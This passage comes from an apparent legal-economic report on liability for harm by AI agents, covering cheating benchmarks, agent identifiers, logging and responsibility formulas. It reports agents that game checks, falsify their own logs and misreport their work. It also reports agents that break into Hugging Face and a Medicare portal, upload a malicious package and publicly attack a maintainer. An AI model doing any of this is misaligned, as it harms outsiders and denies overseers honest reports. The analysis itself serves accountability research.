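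Suppose instead that three companies had been involved. The developer trains the model. The deployer, a testing firm, turns the model into agents and runs the test environment. The user, a bank considering buying the model, orders the test and chooses the tasks. The agents then break into Hugging Face exactly as they did in July.

The testing firm would be in the weakest position. It would have received the alert of 27 June, found the compromise on 5 July and restarted the test on 7 July. By 5 July it would have seen enough of the agents' behaviour to stop the test without the developer's help, which would weaken a defence that it had never seen the model's training records and did not know how readily the model cheated.

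The developer would have a better defence than OpenAI has, because it would not know about the alerts unless the testing firm told it. Hugging Face would have to rely on the training records and argue that a reasonable developer would have studied them and warned its customers that the model tries to get round its limits when it is stuck. The developer might reply that the testing firm's decision to resume, when the compromise was plainly visible, was an intervening cause of the loss. That reply would be stronger if the firm had ignored a specific warning from the developer. The developer could also say that the firm had switched off safeguards that make such behaviour much rarer, unless the developer had agreed to this for the test.

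The bank would probably not be liable, because a bank that ordered a routine test from specialists would have little reason to expect an attack on an outside company. It might have known that many of the tasks were impossible, much as the ticket reseller knew that an agent could hardly buy 50 seats honestly. But the reseller could also foresee which rule its agent would break.

Each company would therefore have only some of the warning signs. The developer would have records of the model's habits, the testing firm would have the alerts, and the bank might know about the impossible tasks. OpenAI had access to all of this and still failed to put it together before the attack. Separate companies would find that harder, particularly if confidentiality clauses stopped them from sharing information. A duty to report serious alerts to the developer would help. If the testing firm had to report the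 alert of 27 June within a day, the developer could warn everyone else who used the model and could no longer claim that it did not know.

In the booking case, a similar warning might come a week earlier, when a guest writes to ask the platform why her claim is marked as withdrawn. If the platform's staff correct her file but leave the agent running, the platform can foresee more false withdrawals, even if it would never have guessed 400 in one night. The developer never sees her message, so a court would have to judge the developer on what its own tests showed or should have shown.

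## Who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost

The developer, the platform and the hotel owner could each have expected some trouble from an agent under pressure to close disputes, but the precautions available to them differed widely in cost and effectiveness. Economists who study accident law think liability should depend on these differences.

### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. Some precautions cost more than the harm they avoid, so preventing every accident is wasteful. He favoured putting liability on the least-cost avoider, the party that can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. That party will then take a precaution whenever it costs less than paying for the accidents it would prevent.

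Often, more than one party could help to prevent an accident. In the economist Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (1987), each party should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it removes, given what the others are already doing. The law should therefore expose to liability every party whose precautions are worth their cost, which may mean several parties or only one. The American judge Learned Hand applied a similar idea to negligence in a 1947 case about a drifting barge, comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

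### Pricing the precautions

To use invented figures, suppose that without precautions, false withdrawals on the platform have a 10% chance each year of costing guests $30,000. The expected loss is $3,000 a year. The developer could train the model to take fewer shortcuts, the platform could audit its agent, or the hotel owner could check the agent's work.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of the loss afterwards | Expected loss afterwards | Net gain |
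|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training by the developer | $40 per deployer | 4% | $1,200 | $1,760 |
| Audit by the platform | $500 | 2% | $600 | $1,900 |
| Checking by the owner | $2,000 | 1% | $300 | $700 |

Training prevents $45 of expected harm for each dollar spent, compared with $4.80 for the audit and $1.35 for the owner's check, but the audit has the largest net gain. A court that could hold only one party liable would choose the developer if it looked at harm prevented per dollar and the platform if it looked at net gain.

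Using both precautions is better than using either alone. If their effects multiply, training leaves 40% of the original risk and the audit leaves 20% of what remains, so the chance of the loss falls to 0.8%. The expected loss falls to $240 at a cost of $540, for a net gain of $2,220. The owner's check would then save another $216 but cost $2,000. On these numbers, the law should expose the developer and the platform to liability, but not the owner.

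A negligence rule would do this if courts knew the figures. If only the platform were strictly liable, the audit would still be worthwhile for it, but better training would depend on platforms bargaining with the developer. A platform that already audits its agent would gain $360 a year from better training, nine times its $40 share of the cost. But that share is $40 only if 1,000 platforms split the developer's $40,000 cost. Even if each paid the full $360, at least 112 would have to agree. Making the developer liable avoids that negotiation.

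### How other numbers change the answer

If the developer adapted the model for only 20 platforms, the same training would cost $2,000 per platform, more than the $1,800 it saves. The platform's audit would then be the better choice. If instead the audit cost $1,000, it would still be worthwhile on its own, but not after the training, because it would then save only $960.

A larger potential loss strengthens the case for making users check the agent's work. If $300,000 were at stake, the owner's check would still save $2,160 after the other two precautions, slightly more than it costs. A firm that uses an agent to move large sums might therefore have a duty to check the agent's work even if a hotel owner does not.

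The owner's check might also cost much less than $2,000, which covers 40 hours at $50 an hour to check all 400 closures. Checking only ten would have exposed the problem in an hour, for $50. If this worked as well as the full check, it would have the largest net gain of any single precaution, $2,650, and would still be worthwhile after the training and the audit. Like the platform's spot checks, though, it would be much less useful against rare failures.

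The effects of the training and the audit may not multiply either. If both stop mostly the same shortcuts, the audit might reduce the remaining risk only from 4% to 3%. It would then cost $500 and prevent $300 of expected harm, so the platform would be right to skip it.

### How much developers can reduce cheating

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

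| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Several | Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

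Comparing models from the same company is especially useful for judging what a developer can do. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 71% less often than Claude Opus 5, a larger fall than the 60% reduction in risk assumed for better training in the booking example. But the estimates are imprecise, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, and other things may have changed between the two versions. OpenAI's models took the first four places less than five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. This could mean that the company improved its models quickly or that the scenarios don't reproduce the conditions that led to the break-in.

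Cheating does not seem to be an unavoidable result of making models more capable. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time in tests of hacking ability, but more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less. It concludes that training methods substantially shape the behaviour. The measured cheating rates are lower bounds, because the software that reviewed the runs may have missed some attempts.

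In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The model whose later training was mainly reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9% of runs, while the other cheated in 0.6%. That difference is larger than the one better training would need to make in the booking example. But Thaman also found that models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Training may suppress cheating mainly when the model can solve the task honestly.

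Further training may not remove the behaviour completely, either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which models were trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and some then rewrote their own reward functions. Retraining did not eliminate the rewriting, although it happened in less than 1% of runs in new settings.

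Published comparisons also give deployers more control. If two models do a job equally well, a deployer can choose the one that cheats less without knowing how either developer trained it. The better these comparisons become, the harder it is for a deployer to argue that it had no way to judge the model.

### Telling an agent not to cheat

An instruction takes almost no effort to write, so even a modest effect would make it worthwhile. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to find a hidden string of text. With no rule against cheating, the agents tried to cheat on 33.0% of the challenges, mostly by searching the web for published solutions.

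The researchers then told the agents to solve the challenges legitimately, and attempts to cheat fell to 18.6%. When they instead listed the forbidden acts, said the test was monitored and threatened automatic failure for cheating, even with the right answer, attempts fell to 8.5%. The rules did not make the agents less useful, since the share of challenges they solved honestly rose from 26.1% with no rule to 36.0% with the mild rule and 34.4% with the stern one.

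The averages hide large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.8's rate of attempted cheating fell from 65.2% of challenges to zero under the stern rule, while Qwen3 Coder Next's stayed at 17.4% throughout. The researchers ran each combination only once and warn that a difference of up to four challenges for a single model could be chance. Some agents also changed their methods. Web cheating fell from 161 cases to 25 under the stern rule, but searches of the test's own files and systems for the answer rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had not searched this way before began to do so.

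Instructions helped much less in *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked seven agents to write prediction programs and raise their scores on a public test. In one task, the same customers or devices could appear in both the practice data and the test, so an agent could look up an earlier value instead of learning to predict a new one. Its program would score well but fail on new customers or devices. Across three such tasks, AI judges found reward hacking in 60.2% of runs. When the researchers added a rule against such shortcuts, the rate fell only to 54.0%. Asking the agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it did not help.

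Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks, because some models took part in both experiments and their results differed. Without a rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cheat on 17.4% of the hacking challenges but cheated in 73.9% of the prediction runs. The stern rule cut GPT-5.4's rate from 56.5% to 8.7% in the first experiment, but a rule in the second cut it only from 62.2% to 37.8%. One plausible reason is that the stern rule made cheating worthless, while agents in the second experiment were still working for a public score that the shortcut raised. Telling the booking agent to treat guests fairly might achieve little while the dashboard still counted false withdrawals as successes.

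Either a deployer or a user can write an instruction of this kind, but wording that works on one job may not work on another. The deployer is better placed to find wording that works reliably, because it can test it on many jobs and then use it for all its customers.

### Better metrics and narrower permissions

One of Thaman's tasks shows how a weak metric can lead to cheating. An agent had to build and evaluate a prediction model, but the submission checker checked only for three performance figures and a file with the right name. The agent read the checker's code, invented plausible figures and saved an empty file, and the submission passed. Thaman's separate grader caught this by recalculating the results on hidden data. The booking dashboard had the same weakness as the checker.

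Narrower permissions can make a shortcut impossible, whereas a better metric may catch it only after the agent has taken it. In another of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to search a large log for certain records. It found a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it. When it couldn't access that file, the same model did the task as intended.

Changes of this kind to the agents' working environment reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without making the agents less successful. That implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. This result is good evidence for deployer liability, because the deployer normally controls the files and tools an agent can reach, and a user often cannot change them. For the booking platform, blocking withdrawals that a guest has not confirmed might be cheaper and more effective than a $500 audit.

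The result may not hold for the newest agents. Thaman tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o3, and a more capable agent may find a route the deployer has not thought to block. Kouremetis and colleagues still recommend controls on the environment, because eight of their 22 models passed at least one challenge by cheating even under the stern rule.

### Human approval

The evidence on human approval is weaker, because much of it comes from ordinary use, where researchers cannot compare the same job with and without an approver. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading oversight, and about 2% a severe case of overstating success. Some agents added code to the main version of a project without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

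In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete. A user who approved the work based on that report would not have known about the deletion. An approval step works only if the software blocks the action until a person agrees and that person can see what the agent actually did.

The hotel owner could not save much time by asking the agent whether it had followed the rules. When AISI asked similar questions of models that had tried to cheat, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The owner would have to open some of the files or call some of the guests, and the cost of the user's check has to include that time.

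### From cheating rates to real losses

None of these experiments measures the chance that an outsider will lose money. Suppose the booking agent handles 1,000 jobs a year and takes a shortcut in 10% of them, and one shortcut in 1,000 causes the $30,000 loss. Those 100 shortcuts create about a 10% chance of the loss each year. If better training reduces the shortcut rate to 4%, the chance falls to about 4%, as in the booking calculation.

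That result depends on the assumption that the training removes harmful and harmless shortcuts equally. If it removes only harmless ones, the cheating rate still falls to 4%, but the chance of the loss remains about 10% and the $40 is wasted. Weil concedes that liability might similarly lead developers to fix embarrassing failures and leave the dangerous ones.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on how researchers count. Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of successful attempts when they gave no rule against it. Two earlier audits of the set of challenges they drew on had found much less. The AI centre at NIST, the American standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and the other audit found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. The new figure is higher partly because the researchers counted more kinds of behaviour as cheating. NIST says its results show what its tool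 detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A court can reasonably compare models' cheating rates only if they come from the same test.

The tests may overstate the danger, because researchers often plant a shortcut and many ordinary jobs offer none as easy. They could also understate it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than it would for a customer.

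Reports from real use come closer to measuring harm. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* sorts 3,607 incidents by severity:

- 40.7% caused no real damage.
- 38.1% caused a minor loss that the user could recover from.
- 17.1% had a significant cost.
- 3.4% caused critical or irreversible harm.

The remainder have no rating. These figures cover all misbehaviour in the collection, and only 6.0% of the incidents are labelled "reward hacking". Users reported the incidents, nobody has verified them, and people are more likely to post about a deleted database than about an untidy file.

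The collection's 3,607 reports also cannot be used to estimate how often agents cause harm, because nobody knows how many jobs agents completed without incident. To replace the invented 10% in the booking example with a real figure, a court or an insurer would need to know how many jobs an agent had done, how many had gone wrong and what each failure had cost. Developers and deployers hold many of those records, but a single hotel owner holds very few.

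## Tracing an agent's act to a responsible person

An injured person has to show whose agent caused the harm before anyone can argue about fault. A claim against a developer requires proof of which model the agent used. A claim against a deployer requires proof of who set the agent up, and a claim against a user requires proof of what the instruction was and who gave it. A court that divides the loss by fault needs all of this evidence.

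The booking guests at least know which platform they used. The link between an agent's act and a human, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, is much harder to establish when an agent approaches a stranger. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and alleged prejudice against AI contributors. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which people can install on their own computers and connect to models from several companies, so neither its operator nor its developer was obvious. Someone claiming to be the operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post.

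This was misuse if the operator ordered the post, but closer to over-optimisation if the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own to get its code accepted, in which case a careless setup or the model's training may have been to blame. The agent's logs could help settle the question, but an anonymous operator can keep them private. To sue for defamation, Shambaugh would first have to find a defendant, perhaps by asking a court to make a website disclose the email address behind the agent's account.

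### What an agent identifier contains

An agent identifier is a credential that links an agent, or one running copy of it, to a model, a deployer and a responsible person. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving one to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session. The paper compares the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one plane and can be used to look up its maintenance history.

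Numbering each run is useful because two runs of the same model can behave differently, for example if one has a harsher instruction or an attacker has hijacked it. Online services already issue access codes to software, but a code usually identifies only a user or device, and only to that service, so it would not help a bank and a booking platform work out that the same agent had caused trouble for both.

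In the simplest version, an identifier has two parts. One part is the same for every copy of the system and changes if the underlying model changes, while the other is unique to the run. The identifier comes with further information, or links to it:

- a system card, which describes the system and its test results
- a database of incidents involving the system
- the identifiers of any agents that started this one or that it started.

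The company that runs the agent would issue the identifier when a session begins. Chan and colleagues suggest that a reloaded session should keep its old identifier, because its history still affects how it behaves. An agent made up of several others would get a new identifier linked to theirs.

The agent would then send its identifier with every request to an outside service. A service that stored the identifier would have a copy of the evidence that the agent's own company could not delete. In one of Chan and colleagues' scenarios, a user's agent creates several more agents through different suppliers, and each new agent makes scam phone calls. The phone company records the identifier behind each call. When victims complain, police can follow the links from those agents to the one that created them, and then to the user.

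A service that receives an identifier has to check that nobody altered it, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with alteration and false issuers. To stop one agent from using another's identifier, the issuer could cryptographically bind each identifier to what its agent sends, much as an existing standard binds information about origin to digital media. These checks do not ensure that the information linked to an identifier is accurate. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system card.

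### Delegated permissions

An identifier can show which agent acted without showing whether anyone allowed it to. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that identifiers also include an agent's certifications and "bound identities", meaning the people or companies tied to it. A delegated credential would also show what those people or companies have allowed the agent to do.

For example, the hotel owner might sign a credential that lets the platform's agent read dispute files and pay refunds of up to $250 until midnight. The agent could then give another company's summarising agent a narrower permission, such as only reading the files. Because each permission would carry the signature of whoever granted it, an outsider could trace the chain back to the owner.

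This credential would not cover recording a withdrawal. If the platform's software had checked the credential, it would have refused all 400 entries. If it had accepted them anyway, the guests would have good evidence against the platform, and the owner would have a signed record of never having authorised withdrawals.

### Forged and missing identifiers

A thief who steals a credential could make its owner look responsible for a stranger's agent. Chan and colleagues warn that innocent users may lack the money or expertise to show that an identity system failed, and that identifiers should not be the only evidence in an investigation. A court could treat a valid signature as a good reason to question the owner, but let the owner show that someone else had the credential.

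Agents that run on open-weight models are harder to trace, because a person who runs one at home has no company to issue it an identifier. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. But these certificates normally confirm only that the applicant controls the website, so a similar service for agents could issue valid identifiers without finding out who was behind each agent.

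Services could also refuse agents without an identifier, or limit how many requests those agents can make. Chan and colleagues favour limits, so that unidentified agents keep some access. A bank could enforce such a rule fairly easily, but the rule would do much less against an agent like MJ Rathbun, which needed only somewhere to publish one blog post.

### Privacy

An identifier that an agent uses across services can reveal a lot about its user. If a hotel owner's agent compares loans, books a doctor and writes to a divorce lawyer, anyone who tracks its identifier across those services could work out what is happening in the owner's life. Chan and colleagues compare this to tracking by website cookies. They also worry that thieves could steal the database that links identifiers to names, that governments could demand access to it, and that services could use identifiers to rank users and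 unfairly turn some away.

They would reduce these risks by limiting what each party can see. A bank might see only that an agent has permission to pay $250, while the authorities could obtain the owner's name for an investigation. They recommend limited trials for activities in which an agent can do the most damage, such as moving money or contacting people. That limit seems reasonable for now, because requiring an identifier for every web search would expose many users while preventing few injuries.

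### Official identity schemes

Estonia has gone furthest towards a national scheme, although it has so far only announced a plan. According to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed the idea of "AI ID codes" in June. The codes would let agents act for people, companies or organisations within defined limits, and let others verify and audit the agents' actions. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) gives examples of the limits. One agent might only view data, while another could prepare a document or a payment, or spend up to a fixed sum.

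CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* describes the plan as unfinished. A state project, RIA's *Reason Reserve*, is preparing the rules and technical foundations that public services would need to check an agent's authority and trace its actions. Estonia already gives its residents digital identities and signatures, which it could use to link each agent to a person. Countries without such a system would have to build one or rely on private companies.

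Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises companies to give each agent its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The framework is voluntary, though a court could use it as evidence of what a careful company does.

The US agency NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026 and asked for comments on how to identify and authorise agents. Common standards would let a bank check credentials from many suppliers in the same way, but a supplier could ignore the standards unless a law or a large customer required them.

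The European Union has no equivalent scheme. CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) urges the EU to start work on one, because existing digital identity systems are built on the assumption that only humans and legally constituted organisations act online.

### What a usable log records

An identifier leads to the right agent and company. To divide the blame, a court also needs a log of what the people and the agent did. Each entry below could change the result in the booking case:

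| Log entry | What it might reveal | Who would look more at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The platform was using a version that the developer had withdrawn. | Platform |
| System prompt | The platform had forbidden withdrawals without a guest's confirmation, and the model ignored this. | Developer |
| Metric | A manager kept counting withdrawals as closures after a warning from staff. | Platform |
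| Instruction | The owner had added "I don't care how". | Owner |
| Permissions | The owner had switched off the confirmation step. | Owner |
| Tool calls | The agent tried to read every file, but a storage company's software returned blank pages. | Storage company |
| Approvals | The owner had approved a screen listing all 400 withdrawals. | Owner |
| Handoffs | Another company's agent had reported that the guests had dropped their claims. | That company |

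A court would have to read the entries together. The ban in the system prompt would help the platform less if the agent still had permission to record withdrawals, because the platform could have removed that permission. The owner's approval would count for little if the screen had shown only "400 disputes ready to close".

The metric is probably the easiest entry to lose, because it is often kept on a manager's dashboard rather than in the agent's software. Without it, the log would contain 400 false withdrawals but no record that each one improved the score. A deployer should therefore save the scoring rule used in each run and the date of any change.

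Separate software should log an agent's actions and keep the log where the agent cannot alter it. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified records of their own actions. An agent's summary of its own work is even less reliable, as the deleted records at Replit showed.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically once its postponed rules apply. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists minimum contents, such as the times of each use and the people who checked the results, only for remote biometric identification. It does not expressly require a company to log the agent's target or the user's exact words. A company could comply and still be unable to show why an agent took a shortcut. Companies must also keep the logs for at least six months, which is short compared with the time people usually have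 to sue.

### Calculating responsibility from the records

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose calculating each party's responsibility from such records, which they call provenance. They begin with how much a party's decisions raised the chance of the harm:

κ = Pr(harm | what happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

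A party's responsibility is then proportional to κ if a reasonably informed actor in its position should have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. A party cannot avoid responsibility by choosing not to test its product or document the risks, because the standard covers what it should have known.

Suppose the events in the booking case created a 90% chance of false withdrawals. The chance would have been 30% with a better-trained model, zero if the platform had required confirmations, and 60% if the owner had set no deadline.

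| Party | Chance without its decisions | κ | Share | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | 0.6 | 33% | $10,000 |
| Platform | 0% | 0.9 | 50% | $15,000 |
| Owner | 60% | 0.3 | 17% | $5,000 |

The three values of κ add up to 1.8, so each party's share is its κ divided by 1.8. If the owner could not have foreseen the harm, the owner would owe nothing, the developer would owe $12,000 and the platform would owe $18,000.

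This calculation assigns the whole loss to the three parties. Hu and colleagues also allow for a remainder that falls on institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that had the power to close a gap and failed to. But the remainder is defined as whatever the parties do not bear, and proportionality fixes only the ratios between the parties' shares. The formula cannot give a dollar amount until someone decides how much the institutions should bear.

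Like the "but for" test, the formula can also miss a real contribution. If the platform's target and the owner's deadline were each enough to cause the false withdrawals, removing either one alone would change nothing. Both would have a κ of zero, although together they caused the harm.

The formula also leaves out how much care a party took. A developer that had done everything reasonable to discourage shortcuts could still owe a share if its model contributed and some false withdrawals were foreseeable. In this respect the proposal is closer to strict liability than to negligence.

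Hu and colleagues then score each party on several dimensions of responsibility, such as law, morality, standards and regulation, and take a weighted average. Suppose the platform bears 80% of the responsibility under the law but 20% under technical standards. With equal weights, its overall share is 50%, or $15,000. If the law gets three-quarters of the weight, the platform's share rises to 65%, or $19,500.

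The weights come from what Hu and colleagues call "domain-specific governance", and the parties should record them before using the agent. How to set them remains an open question. Hu and colleagues expect people to disagree, but reply that written weights at least expose value judgements that would otherwise stay hidden. That is an advantage over an unexplained percentage from a jury. But the developer and the platform might agree on weights that suit them both, and the guests would have no say.

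The proposal's experiments support the narrower claim that an agent's log can be used to predict whether its task will fail. Hu and colleagues built a monitor that makes this prediction while the agent works, and trained versions did much better than random guessing on four sets of tasks. In one set, which involved using websites, a badly aimed search about a quarter of the way through a task gave a 51% risk of failure.

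Predicting a failure is different from finding its cause. The highest risk in that set, 86%, came when an agent returned to the home page early on, but this may only be a sign that the agent was already lost. Hu and colleagues attribute the badly aimed search to the search tool's developer, for not setting clear limits, but that is their interpretation and was not measured by the monitor. Such a monitor could help a company stop an agent in time, but a court can't yet use it to decide whether a developer owes $10,000 or $5,000.

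Hu and colleagues also answer the complaint that record-keeping would slow down useful products. They believe a lack of trust holds back agents more than record-keeping does. This may be true of a hospital choosing an agent, but small deployers would still feel the burden, especially if they had to test every new combination of tools.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI did not tell the agency that ran the site until almost three months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's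 public health insurance scheme.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally. |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email during a daily check. |
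| 15 September | The agency confirmed that its portal had a vulnerability. |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. |

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation.

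OpenAI's admission settled who was responsible, but until September only the company seems to have known of the connection. The 54-day delay between the breach and 12 August was mainly due to a failure of monitoring. OpenAI found the incident only by searching the records of billions of past runs, which it began doing after the Hugging Face intrusion.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and chose to wait. The company said it had wanted to investigate and give the government a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). If OpenAI had reported the weakness in August, Services Australia could have closed it earlier, leaving other attackers less time to find it.

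An agent identifier might not have helped much here. The agent got in without an account or password, and nothing obliged it to identify itself. If its requests had carried an identifier, the agency could have contacted OpenAI directly, but it would first have had to notice the intrusion. A duty to notify victims within a few days of discovering a breach would have been more useful. OpenAI told Australians that its new monitoring would detect such activity and alert staff for urgent review, which might also shorten the time to discovery.

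### Records in the hands of a likely defendant

The company that keeps the best records of an agent's behaviour is often the one an injured person wants to sue, so it has a reason to delete damaging entries or never create them.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in 14 other states sent OpenAI a letter on 3 August asking it to preserve 11 categories of material. These included records of how it discovered the intrusion, any earlier unauthorised access by its agents, staff concerns about safeguards, and the notes that agents had reportedly left for future versions of themselves. The letter warned that courts could impose sanctions if OpenAI failed to preserve evidence and the states later sued. The states also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it controlled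 them.

The letter's category for earlier unauthorised access covers the Medicare breach, which the public learned about seven weeks later. A letter limited to Hugging Face could have left out records of that breach.

A request to preserve records does not require anyone to disclose them, but the subpoena that the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August does require a response. Neither can recover an entry that OpenAI never made. The booking guests would be in a weaker position than the states, because the platform might have routinely deleted its logs before a guest hired a lawyer. For small claims like theirs, automatic retention of logs is more useful than a preservation letter. So is a rule like the EU's for product claims, which lets a court presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence.

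Outside assessors can help trace responsibility if they have access before a dispute begins. The three researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack arrived too late to see what OpenAI's staff had known before it. An assessor with ongoing access could have seen the alert of 27 June and recorded who received it. That assessor would still need to be free to choose what to examine and to report findings without the company's approval.

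A small platform could not afford a resident assessor, but it could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the log's contents, and changing even one entry would produce a different code. The outside body would learn nothing about the guests' complaints. If the platform later produced a log in which the hotel owner had ordered false withdrawals, the guests' lawyers could check it against the code deposited that night. The check would expose later tampering, but not an entry that was false or missing from the start.

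## What a persistent identity and a record of past behaviour can show

A log of one night can show how the booking agent closed 400 disputes. If the platform keeps such logs for a year under one agent identifier, a court can also work out what the platform knew before a particular night, and a hotel owner can estimate how the agent will handle the next job. A marketplace can also turn the logs into a public rating, in the hope that an agent with a good reputation will behave better to protect it.

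A record of an agent's past behaviour can prove what the platform knew, as long as the platform is still the same company. The record can predict what the agent will do only if the agent keeps behaving as it did, and it can act as a deterrent only if the agent changes its conduct when its rating is at stake.

### The first offence and the tenth

An employer can be liable for a third theft by its locksmith if it kept sending him into customers' homes after two customers had reported thefts. American lawyers call this negligent supervision or retention, and the claimant usually must show that the employer knew, or should have known, that the worker was a risk. Some courts also require the worker to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot do. But the guests could use the same kind of evidence in an ordinary negligence claim against the platform.

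Suppose the platform runs its agent overnight 100 times a year. Before anything had gone wrong, it might have expected false withdrawals to cost guests about $3,000 a year, so a $10,000-a-year confirmation step would not have looked worthwhile. Now suppose the agent has recorded false withdrawals on nine of the last 100 nights, costing guests $30,000 each time. The platform should expect about nine more bad nights in the next 100, or $270,000 of losses, and the confirmation step would prevent losses of 27 times its cost. A jury could therefore find the platform careless for omitting the step before a tenth offence, even if it would have excused the same omission before the first.

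The number of offences can differ between companies. If the nine earlier incidents happened on nine other platforms, and each platform told the developer, this is the current platform's first offence but the developer's tenth. The developer would then have to explain why it had not warned its other customers.

Earlier incidents count only if they are similar enough to suggest a precaution. The platform would learn little about false withdrawals from a history of slow replies to guests. Under American evidence rules, a lawyer generally can't use a human worker's past thefts to argue that the worker probably stole again, but can use them to prove that the employer knew of the risk.

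AI companies now publish such histories of their own models. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database.

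Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour. Claude Fable 5 had reasoned its way to fixing prices in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials. The company called the new incidents more severe but not a new kind of failure. Their greater severity would not help Anthropic much in a negligence claim, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Anthropic could reply that price-fixing in a simulation did little to make a break-in foreseeable, though the search for credentials is more similar to one.

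Using system cards as evidence of knowledge could tempt developers to publish less, unless courts also ask what a careful developer would have found.

### Why reputation works on people

The case for deterrence comes from markets such as eBay, where strangers trade because each can see the other's past behaviour. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, describe reputation as a loop. Customers rate a seller's behaviour, the rating affects whether the next customer trusts the seller, and the prospect of losing customers gives the seller a reason to behave well. On eBay, sellers with strong histories can charge more. An Uber driver whose rating falls too low can lose access to the app.

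They cite a result from evolutionary biology on when people will go on helping strangers in the expectation that others will help them later:

q > c/b

Here q is the chance of knowing the other party's reputation, c is the cost of helping and b is the benefit to the person helped. If helping costs $2 and is worth $10, q must be above 20% for cooperation to last. Suppose people can look up 30% of the agents they meet, but half of those records describe an earlier version that behaved differently. Only 15% of encounters would then involve a useful reputation, which is below the 20% threshold, so cooperation would break down.

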